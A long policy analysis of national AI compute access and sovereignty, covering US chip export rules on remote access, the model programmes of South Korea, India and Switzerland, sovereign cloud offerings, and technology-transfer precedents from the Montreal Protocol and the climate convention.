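Most states would probably gain more by running a model than by training one. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so one copy fits on three servers with eight H100s each, which leaves some memory for users' requests. Ten thousand H100s could run about 400 copies, and each copy can serve many people at once.

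### Monitoring and withdrawal

The operator of a shared machine gives every project an account with a fixed number of hours. Software assigns the chips and records who used them and for how long, so the operator can suspend a project about as fast as an API provider can close an account. The operator knows much less about the content of the work. A large training run is easy to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the operator can't tell from the usage record whether the model is being trained on Estonian text or virology data.

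When chips belong to the recipient, the supplier's government has most of its influence before the sale. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in January 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the closest thing to a worldwide system of compute quotas. It would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, apart from chips imported under special approvals, and it added export controls on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. American licence instructions reprinted by CustomsMobile in August 2026 still included directions for adding up the computing power going to a country with a quota.

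Control over chips is weaker once they have been sold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports guidance that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules need not stop using chips they already have. Chips at home therefore resemble downloaded weights. If the supplier stops selling, the loss grows slowly as the chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. A state that rents compute abroad loses all of it at once if the provider cuts off access, and then has to find another provider.

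### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The guidance on installed chips left open a gap that Chinese companies had used. American rules stopped them from buying the best chips, but they could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has restricted such rentals since 19 November.

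The official text requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or its parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list includes China, Iran and North Korea. It also includes poor countries such as Afghanistan, Haiti and Cambodia, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A national AI programme in Cambodia would therefore need American approval to rent computing power on a large scale.

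If a data centre starts serving such companies after its chips are delivered, even years later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators of data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they continue without a licence, they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each case individually. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

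*How much is significant?* The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is

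$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 chips from TechCrunch. At 35% utilisation, 760 chips would take almost two and a half years to match the training run of the largest published Chinese model. A company can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are connected to work as one.

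The limit does much less to prevent misuse of existing models. At $2 an hour each, 760 chips cost about $1.1 million a month, roughly the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker when it tried to make its own open model dangerous. A company could retrain downloaded weights on that scale without needing a licence under this rule.

BIS relies on suppliers to enforce the limit by questioning their customers. A chip exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its users and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a Chinese company. A data centre in Norway may therefore have to tell an American supplier who owns its customers,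 and perhaps what those customers are training.

BIS also claims that an older rule already covered some of these rentals. In its view, chips bought for a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company always needed a licence, and anyone who read the rule more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, but data-centre owners could still face penalties for contracts they thought were legal.

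### Five countries that now need licences

The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up in China or another restricted country. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. According to the official text, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules.

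Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in these five countries if exporters file regular reports. A supplier needs a licence to send a cluster of Nvidia chips to the University of São Paulo, but not to send the same chips to a Microsoft data centre in the same city. The rule makes it harder for these states to own chips than to rent them from American companies, although renting is the arrangement Washington could end most quickly. Renting may also become less dependable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that President Trump has recently talked about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad.

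The UAE keeps its list of approved recipients under the new rule, but those recipients must still follow the restrictions on how they use the chips. G42 would need a licence, like anyone else, to rent several thousand chips to a Chinese company.

The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The benefit to outside states is limited, because the June order to Anthropic relied on other powers.

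### The first effects

Few of the rule's effects were visible within weeks, and the licensing deadline for existing customers has not yet passed. The clearest reported effect is on Chinese developers, whose next open models may arrive later. Fraza (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Reuters, reports that they will have to look for compute in Europe and from Chinese chipmakers. Europe can't replace much of the compute they lose, because the rule covers American chips there too.

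Operators of data centres in third countries have to act before the deadline, and even those with no Chinese customers have to spend money proving that they have none. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to demand the information they now need about customers' ownership and use. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest.

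Some host governments were already tightening their own checks. The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The requirement might help Malaysia argue for easier treatment, but BIS has not said what a country must do to get off the list of five.

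## National AI programmes in South Korea, India and Switzerland

States with enough chips can train their own models, and South Korea, India and Switzerland have all paid to do so, although their ministries and companies can already rent American models cheaply and download Chinese ones for free. This may be because governments want models, machines and skills under their own control more than they want access to someone else's. If so, a single project that offered other countries only an API would leave many of them dissatisfied, and some would keep building their own models.

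Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference: what people pay for is better evidence of what they want than what they say. It works less well for governments, which usually have several aims at once. Suppose a government builds its own model whenever

$$p\,\Delta D + B > C$$

*C* is the extra cost of building a model over using foreign ones, *p* is the chance of being cut off from them, and Δ*D* is how much having its own model would reduce the state's losses in a cut-off. *B* is every other benefit, such as jobs, better performance in Korean or political credit for the minister. A government that builds has shown only that *p*Δ*D* + *B* exceeds *C*. If *B* alone exceeds *C*, the programme makes sense even to people who think a cut-off will never happen.

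### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry launched its national model project in June 2025 and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The first budget was about 200 billion won ($136 million; The Korea Times, 2025), or less than $3 per South Korean. The ministry chose five teams, supported them with chips and planned to eliminate the weaker ones until two remained.

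Every team had to train its model from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for fine-tuning existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* says Naver had used part of an Alibaba model directly. The ministry also dropped a team led by NC AI. Neither company wanted to reapply, and the start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the vacant place.

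In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, so Motif's 47 became 11.75, as Han explains in *Second Round of Dokpamo* (2026). Its ten-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points. Users gave Motif 14.1 points, compared with an average of 17.6. The ministry wanted models that people would use and told reporters that Motif's was weaker in that respect, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

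The ministry also reported that Korea was catching up. According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, the gap on the same index between the world's top model and Korea's best had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first round, and Korea's best model ranked about sixth among open-weight models. But that model was made by Motif, which was not among the three teams still in the competition. The best of those three, Upstage, was 26 points behind the world's top model. China's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had scored 51 in June.

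SK Telecom's model, one of the survivors, reached the gold-medal standard on this year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the index is a poor guide to how well a model writes Korean. But for general work, a Korean company could download a considerably stronger model from China than any the competition was still supporting.

### Korea's larger bet

South Korea began its competition a year before the US order of June 2026, but the order may help explain why the government then decided to spend so much more. Announcing the August results, vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that export controls were becoming a reality and that Korea's need for its own high-performance models had grown more urgent, OhmyNews reports.

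In October Ryu announced a separate frontier AI project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, more than twenty times the first budget and about $67 for each South Korean. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this should provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is almost $290,000 a chip, so the sum presumably covers much other equipment too. The rest would buy training data. The government would take shares, possibly in a new company that brings the leading developers together, and the developers would have to match its investment.

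Ryu dated the change in thinking to April, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, two months before the order. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats and wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could widen greatly. Korean officials have expressed fear of both falling behind and being cut off, and either fear would lead to a budget like this.

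The project's first goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. South Korea would therefore spend $3.5 billion, not counting the companies' share, on a model close to those it can already download. This is the strongest evidence from the three countries that a government wants more than a good model to use, because it would not need to spend the money for that alone.

The older competition continues, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March. On 2 December the National Assembly passed next year's budget, which gives the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026).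 The published summary doesn't list the frontier project separately.

### India's Sarvam

India's government has supported several AI models rather than a single national one. They include BharatGen, which covers 22 Indian languages, but the best known come from Sarvam AI in Bengaluru. Sarvam's six-month grant of chips comes to about 18 million chip-hours, worth some $36 million at $2 per chip-hour, or less than three cents per Indian.

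Sarvam first took the cheaper approach of adapting an existing model. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, an open model from the French company Mistral with extra training in Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Some Indian critics were unimpressed that a national champion had built on a foreign model. In February 2026 Sarvam announced a model with 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, and it later published the weights. In Sarvam's own tests, this model roughly matched open models of similar size and did better in Indian languages. One of those models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had been free to download for six months when Sarvam announced its own.

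*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sarvam promises its customers a voice assistant that understands their dialect and processes their speech on Indian servers under Indian law. A foreign company could offer most of this if it thought the market was worth the effort.

India's government seems less worried about dependence elsewhere. Its platforms stay on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to Sacra's investor research piece *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The prime minister responded publicly to the June order by asking for broad access to American models, while Korea's vice minister used the threat of export controls to argue for building more.

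### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. A Kenyan university with enough chips could repeat the whole training process and change any step, which it can't do with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Few developers publish this much, although the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does much the same with its OLMo models.

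The team trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40% of the text was not in English. The team excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if it had collected the text before the opt-out.

A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For the larger model that gives

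$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about a third as many as the largest published Chinese model needed. At 35% of an H100's speed this takes roughly 5 million chip-hours, or $10 million at $2 an hour. Switzerland already owned the machine, a public supercomputer called Alps. The wider research programme behind Apertus also received about 20 million Swiss francs.

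In the Apertus project's own technical report, the larger model averaged 67.5% on language and common-sense tests. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, published 13 months earlier, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, published a year earlier, averaged 69.8%. Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming. So Switzerland paid for a model about a year behind free models of the same size and gave it away to everyone, including other states. That looks more like publicly funded science than a bid for national control.

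### What each country controls

A national system has several layers, and a state can depend on foreigners for some while controlling others.

| Layer | South Korea | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, with a Korean alternative on trial | Mostly Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Cloud | Korean operators | Indian operators for training, AWS for government platforms | Public supercomputer |
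| Model | Korean companies' own | Sarvam's own | Public universities' own, and anyone can repeat the training |
| Data | Public money for buying more | Mainly Indian data sets | Public web text in many languages |
| Staff | Large companies and start-ups | Start-ups and universities | Universities and a public computing centre |

South Korea, India and Switzerland each have their own model, trained on American chips. About 83% of the public money in Korea's frontier project is for Nvidia hardware that the US government could refuse to license. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, but the partnership is far from replacing 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani classify South Korea as partially sovereign for such reasons. Of the 12 countries and blocs they compare, they call only the United States and China fully sovereign.

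Trained staff are probably the most valuable result of these governments' spending. Engineers who have trained one model can train another, which shortens the wait for a substitute if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. Engineers at Naver and Motif still have these skills, even though their companies lost South Korea's competition.

### "Sovereign" products from American companies

A government that doesn't want to build its own AI can buy products marketed as "sovereign". Meinhardt and colleagues, writing for Stanford HAI in July 2026, surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them.

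Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres that it can sometimes install within 90 days, and the survey found them in 25 countries. The buyer, often the national telephone company, keeps the data at home and runs the machines itself. But it would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another maker's chips. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

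Microsoft, Google and AWS sell three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the simplest, the American company runs the service but stores the data locally and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. In the second, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. France has two, S3NS on Google's software and Bleu on Microsoft's. The third kind runs on the customer's premises, disconnected from the supplier's global network, and is mostly for armies and intelligence services.

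Only the third kind clearly helps in a cut-off like the one in June. Storing data in Frankfurt would not keep a ministry's service running if the US government ordered Microsoft to stop providing it. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any such order in court, which Meinhardt and her colleagues take as an admission that the US government still has power over the service. A locally run cloud might keep working for longer, until it needed an update. Meinhardt and her colleagues also question how disconnected some of the disconnected systems really are.

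OpenAI offers even less control over the model. Under its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 projects in June, governments can adapt ChatGPT to local needs but can't inspect the underlying model or retrain it themselves. Iceland contributed language data in return for access. OpenAI also planned a large data centre in Britain but unilaterally shelved the plan.

The survey covers only what the companies advertise in their main programmes, so it can't show how any product would behave in a real cut-off. It also reports real benefits, such as keeping citizens' records in the country and giving some local developers good chips for the first time.

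### Other reasons to build

Language is the most obvious alternative explanation for the three programmes, but it doesn't fully explain them. Foreign models often do badly in languages with little text online, and Californian companies have little reason to improve their models' Romansh. But a government that wanted only better Hindi or Korean could spend far less by retraining a foreign open model, as Sarvam first did. South Korea instead eliminated a leading team for starting from foreign models.

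The rule is also a strange way to prepare for a cut-off, since Alibaba couldn't have taken its component back. Training from scratch protects the ability to make the next model without foreign help. That ability is useful if China stops publishing weights, but an industry ministry hoping to create Korean AI companies would also want it.

Industrial policy explains a lot of the Korean spending. Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* that the government planned to counter low growth by spending 21.3 trillion won on semiconductors, data centres and physical AI (robots and other machines). The frontier project's use of shares instead of grants also fits industrial policy, because the public would receive some of the profit.

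Prestige is another possible motive, though probably not the government's main one. Ryu described Korea as one of the world's three leading AI powers, and SK Telecom (2025) announced its first model in similar terms, but the government eliminated the only Korean model in the world's top ten.

Nvidia has also encouraged governments to think they need their own AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling audiences this in 2023, before most of these programmes existed, and may have made ministers more receptive to the idea. Korea's spending on Nvidia chips is weak evidence of this, though, because a government with any other motive would buy the same chips.

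Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a workshop which concluded that the main driver of AI sovereignty is a desire to manage dependence. The workshop took place on 17 June 2026, five days after the order to Anthropic, when many people were thinking about dependence. The participants were experts from industry, universities and civil society, who don't set the budgets of national AI programmes.

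Some of South Korea's future choices would be better evidence of its motives for funding domestic AI than anyone's explanation. If the United States gave it a supply guarantee that it believed, the government should spend less if it was worried about cut-offs, but carry on if it wanted jobs or prestige. Willingness to build a model jointly with Japan would also suggest a concern about cut-offs, since a shared model would protect South Korea from an American cut-off without giving it a national champion. The easiest check is whether ministries have tested running essential services on the domestic model, because a government that has paid billions for a fallback and never tried switching to it probably had other reasons for buying it.

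So far, the evidence that these programmes reflect a wish for independence is fairly good in South Korea, though that motive is mixed with industrial policy, and weak in India and Switzerland. The early programmes cost a few dollars or even a few cents per person, which a government might spend on a modest hope of better language tools. Korea's frontier project is the first of these programmes large enough for its cost to be much evidence of a wish for independence.

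### The case for adopting foreign models

Most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it, and a country can use a model it didn't build. A country that puts money and engineers into a weaker domestic model can't use them to bring a better foreign one into hospitals and factories. In Chatham House's version of this argument, middle powers work with frontier developers on smaller, cheaper models. It describes this as a strategic choice rather than a surrender, and gives the UAE as its example.

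South Korean experts have made a related objection to their own government. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that once Korea's planned frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably use it instead of the national one. Companies can already choose Claude or Kimi instead. Bae responds that industry doesn't always need a huge model, and that cost, speed and security matter too. That is true, but small open models from abroad can meet many of those needs.

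A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose frontier AI adds 1% to South Korea's output of about $1.8 trillion, or $18 billion a year, and that Chinese open models would preserve 80% of this if the Americans cut Korea off. The shortfall is then $3.6 billion a year. Suppose, generously, that Korea's own frontier model would remove all of it, and that the chance of a cut-off during the model's useful life is 30%. As insurance, the $3.5 billion project pays for itself only if the cut-off lasts more than three years:

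$$\frac{3.5}{0.3 \times 3.6} \approx 3.2$$

If China had also stopped publishing weights and Korea had no other fallback, a cut-off of about eight months would be enough. All of these numbers except the cost and the size of the economy are guesses, but they suggest that a domestic model is poor insurance against losing American access alone and much better against losing both suppliers.

A country that builds its own AI models can also adopt foreign ones. South Korea lets its companies use whatever models they like, so its national project doesn't reduce their productivity unless it takes engineers or chips they need. The case for adopting foreign models instead of building is much stronger when a government forces everyone to use its own weaker model.

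### Building together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for a third course, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share what needs scale, including large training runs, computing centres, testing and some data, while each country kept control of its own applications. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers partnerships based on complementary strengths to pursuing full independence.

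Brookings accepts much of the case for adoption. It says that cheap Chinese open weights weaken the commercial argument for another general model, and that a coalition should use foreign models where it can adapt them securely. The coalition would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and factories, where regulators may refuse a Chinese controller at any price and where Japan and Korea have useful industrial data. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies so that developers have customers from the start.

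Japan has begun a similar effort at national scale. Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, is building models for robots and industry. It too will depend on American hardware, because it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, nearly three times as many as Korea's frontier project.

The plan's main weakness is funding. According to Brookings, a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. European governments also still compete over who hosts the machines and whose company leads. Pooling would improve on the present arrangement by avoiding the cost of several similar models, even if the coalition never approached American spending.

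The United States might also object to a coalition of allies. South Korea, Japan and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies. Brookings expects that the United States might respond to such a coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences. That would give South Korea, which is waiting for 10,000 chips from Nvidia, a strong reason to hesitate.

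## Technology transfer under the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention

Governments argued about whether to buy a technology or learn to make it long before language models existed. The Montreal Protocol and the climate convention promise poorer states help with technology in very similar words. Countries stopped using nearly all the chemicals they set out to ban under the Montreal Protocol. Emissions have kept rising under the climate convention, however, and poorer states still complain that rich ones have transferred little technology.

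In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments agreed to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which in the 1980s were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean circuit boards. The UN climate convention of 1992 covers greenhouse gases, which come from power stations, vehicles, farms, steelworks and many other sources. States added targets later, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

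### What poorer states asked for

Poorer states had done little to damage the ozone layer, but many of their people were about to buy refrigerators, which used ozone-depleting chemicals. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990, its 60 members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of these chemicals. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warned that a hundred UN members were still outside the Protocol, including India and China, which together had over a third of the world's people.

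UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records delegates' complaints. One said that the limits on CFCs had forced his country to turn away investors. Another pointed out that rich states could write laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology, yet these states claimed they couldn't guarantee the transfer of ozone-friendly technology. A third thought the transfer should be free.

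Some of these countries wanted the means to make CFC substitutes as well as the substitutes. Thailand made no CFCs, so it would import its coolant either way. India, China and South Korea had their own CFC manufacturers. If they could only buy the substitutes, they would close a domestic industry and buy from its foreign competitors. Indian firms had bought their CFC technology as recently as the late 1980s, for $1.5 million, and were still recovering the cost.

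### What the Montreal Protocol promises

The 1987 treaty already gave poorer states a ten-year delay. Under *Article 5*, as published by UNEP, a developing country qualifies if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. In London the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, which gave poorer states until 2010. Rich states later brought their deadline forward to 1996, so the gap grew to 14 years.

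The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which is set out in UNEP's *Article 10*. Rich states finance it in proportion to their UN dues and in addition to their other aid. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty. For example, a refrigerator factory can claim the cost of replacing its CFC equipment, but not the cost of an expansion it had already planned.

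UNEP's *Article 10A* requires every party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach poorer states quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions". The same wording appears in *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a draft that UNEP's executive director circulated the day before the meeting ended. The article's weakness is that it binds governments, but private companies owned most of the technology and could refuse to sell it even after their governments had taken every practicable step.

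Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol makes poorer states' capacity to comply depend on richer states providing money and technology. A state that has done all it can, and still fails because the help was inadequate, may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must discuss the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can begin non-compliance proceedings against that state. The protection is temporary because the parties decide what happens next.

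### Seven votes each

A committee of fourteen states runs the Multilateral Fund, with seven from the poorer group (the recipients) and seven from the rest (the donors). The chair alternates between the groups each year. Under its rules in UNEP's *Annex V*, the committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. If all fourteen states vote, a proposal needs ten votes, at least four from each group, so any four donors or any four recipients can block it. Votes aren't weighted by contribution, as they often are in jointly owned ventures.

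The full meeting of the parties can use the same double majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers. The new schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it, which few international bodies can do. In practice the parties nearly always agree without a vote, but each group negotiates knowing that the other can't outvote it.

### Money and results

The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million for India and China if they joined. At the London meeting, Britain similarly offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

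Rich countries have put more than $4 billion into the Multilateral Fund, which spends it on closing chemical plants, converting factories, training technicians and customs officers, and setting up a national office for the work in each country. Seidel and Ye (2015) report in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* that the Protocol had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances by then. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by 2066 over Antarctica.

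*A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that India secured $82 million to cut its CFC production from 18,000 tonnes a year to zero by 2010. Four manufacturers received $80 million of this as compensation, and the article complains that they wouldn't tell the public how they were spending it.

### The price of HFC-134a

The technology clause worked much less well, at least for firms that wanted to make the most valuable substitutes. The best-known dispute concerns HFC-134a, a coolant that does not harm ozone and replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners. A few multinationals, including DuPont and Britain's ICI, controlled the technology.

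In a case study from *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Jha and Hoffmann's collection for the UN's trade and development body, an Indian company says a multinational quoted it $25 million for the technology. The multinational also suggested a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a limit on exports from India, but the Indian company rejected both.

Indian producers thought the HFC-134a technology was worth $8 million at most, assuming the chemical would sell for $4.50 a kilogram. By 1997 the price had fallen to $3 or less, and they reduced their estimate to $2 million. They also worried that if they entered the market late, foreign producers that had already recovered their investment could cut prices further and drive them out.

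The $25 million figure comes from the company's account, and the study names neither buyer nor seller. A World Bank expert group put the fee at $10 million to $25 million, so the quotation was at the top of that range. A fee can be a normal market price and still be more than a latecomer can recover. The other terms are better evidence of a wish to limit competition, because a supplier that wanted only a fair payment would have no need to restrict exports.

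Indian firms had similar trouble with a substitute for halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals in some fire extinguishers. The patent owners would accept only joint ventures that they controlled.

South Korea tried to develop HFC-134a itself. A government plan from about 1990, in KDI's *C F C 대체기술 개발계획*, set aside 10.7 billion won, about $15 million at the time, for HFC-134a and several other substitutes. A state research institute was to lead most of the work, with Ulsan Chemical, a company, as a partner. The whole research budget was smaller than the fee the Indian company says it was quoted for one chemical, but the budget probably excluded the cost of the plants.

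Korea's imports of HFC-134a rose from 7 tonnes in 1992 to 1,904 tonnes in 1995. Its CFC producers, like India's, were locally owned, and Jha and Hoffmann's study of India suggests that the Korean firms may also have had difficulty buying technology without giving up control.

### What the Fund would pay for

The Multilateral Fund could in principle have settled the argument by paying the fee, since the parties' 1990 list of eligible costs includes patents, designs and royalties. Seidel and Ye say that estimates of the Fund's needs should continue to allow for licence fees. Yet Down To Earth reports that the Fund did not cover the high cost of patented technology. Jha and Hoffmann make the narrower claim that help for Indian chemical producers was limited to closing plants or leaving them idle, and that the Fund had not yet begun to examine technology purchases of this kind.

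India suggested requiring patent owners to sell on reasonable terms, with the Fund making up the difference if those terms were too low. Donors did not accept this. They had also insisted that the Fund support a country's home-grown technology only if the country promised never to ask for technology transfer money in the same sector, so a country whose research failed would have had neither its own technology nor the Fund's help in acquiring someone else's.

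Two Indian companies, SRF and Navin Fluorine, therefore helped pay for research at a public institute in Hyderabad. The researchers hoped to have a commercial process by the end of 1998, but India got one later than that. SRF (2017) described itself as the only Indian maker of HFC-134a, using technology developed in India. The IFC, the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, makes the same statement in *SRF 2022 Loan*.

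At the end of 2014, SRF also agreed to buy DuPont's business in medical-grade HFC-134a, a propellant used in asthma inhalers. According to SRF (2015), the deal included the technology for SRF to build its own plant. BioSpectrum's *SRF buys Dupont's pharma propellant business* (2015) reports a price of $20 million. DuPont was about to separate this part of the company, so it no longer had much reason to keep a competitor out.

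C2ES (2015), an American research group, notes that countries could choose how to use the money they received from the Fund for closing CFC production, and that China put some of it into a new HFC-134a plant. The Fund thus helped to build a competitor to the multinationals without buying a licence from one.

### Were patents really the obstacle?

Some American researchers think the patent problem has been exaggerated. C2ES argues that older patents were already expiring when poorer states' limits took effect. IGSD's *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) says that patents have not stopped developing countries from expanding production, because the grace period gives patents time to expire. It adds that firms can form joint ventures or buy licences, and that the Japanese company Daikin offered some of its patents on another coolant for free.

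This argument has some merit, since India and China both came to make HFC-134a. But a patent on a chemical is often followed by others. A World Bank study cited by Jha and Hoffmann found that every producer held at least one worldwide patent on making or purifying HFC-134a. Even the older routes needed catalysts protected by newer patents or trade secrets, and many of these patents would last beyond 2010. A newcomer could make the chemical, but not necessarily at a competitive price.

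Patents could also block exports. In January 2009 an American trade judge made an initial finding that HFC-134a from the Chinese company Sinochem infringed a patent held by Ineos, according to ACHR News' *Ineos Wins Patent Dispute* (2009). The judge recommended barring all of Sinochem's HFC-134a from the United States.

So patents delayed these countries' entry into the business and reduced its rewards, but they did not prevent the phase-out. A country without the technology could import the coolant or use a cheaper substitute that anyone could make. Down To Earth's *The gas game* says that developing countries turned to HCFCs, which still damage ozone, though less than CFCs, and which they now have to phase out too. Importing protected the ozone layer as well as manufacturing did, but it did not give India what it had asked for.

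### The climate convention's promises

In 1990, donors did not want to repeat the arrangement. One major prospective contributor said in London that the Fund should not set a precedent for other negotiations, and Article 10 states that its financial mechanism does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental problems. The climate convention followed two years later.

Article 4.5 of the climate convention requires rich states to take all practicable steps to "promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate, the transfer of, or access to," clean technologies and know-how. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's clause, but "as appropriate" leaves the amount to the donors, and "or access to" means selling the equipment may be enough. Article 4.7 makes the extent of poorer states' efforts depend on finance and technology, as the protocol does, but it has no procedure for a state to invoke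 when the help doesn't come. The convention also set no firm limits from which those states could be excused.

In 2010 the parties to the climate convention created a Technology Mechanism. It has a committee that gives policy advice and a centre that answers requests for technical help, such as a study of which irrigation system would suit a dry region. The centre's projects usually cost up to about $250,000 each, which is enough to pay for good advice but not for a factory or a valuable patent.

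Article 10 of the 2015 Paris Agreement describes a shared "long-term vision" for technology and creates a framework to guide the convention's Technology Mechanism. It requires that poorer states receive support, including financial support, but does not specify how much or set conditions for transfer.

In an opinion piece from an Indian defence institute, IDSA (2013), the writer calls Montreal's financial mechanism "far less stringent" on technology transfer than the climate convention, and fears that India would pay American patent holders for yet another change of coolant. This reading was useful to India, which was then resisting attempts to bring HFCs under Montreal. The fear about patents was reasonable, given the HFC-134a dispute, but the climate convention had no better record of making patent holders sell.

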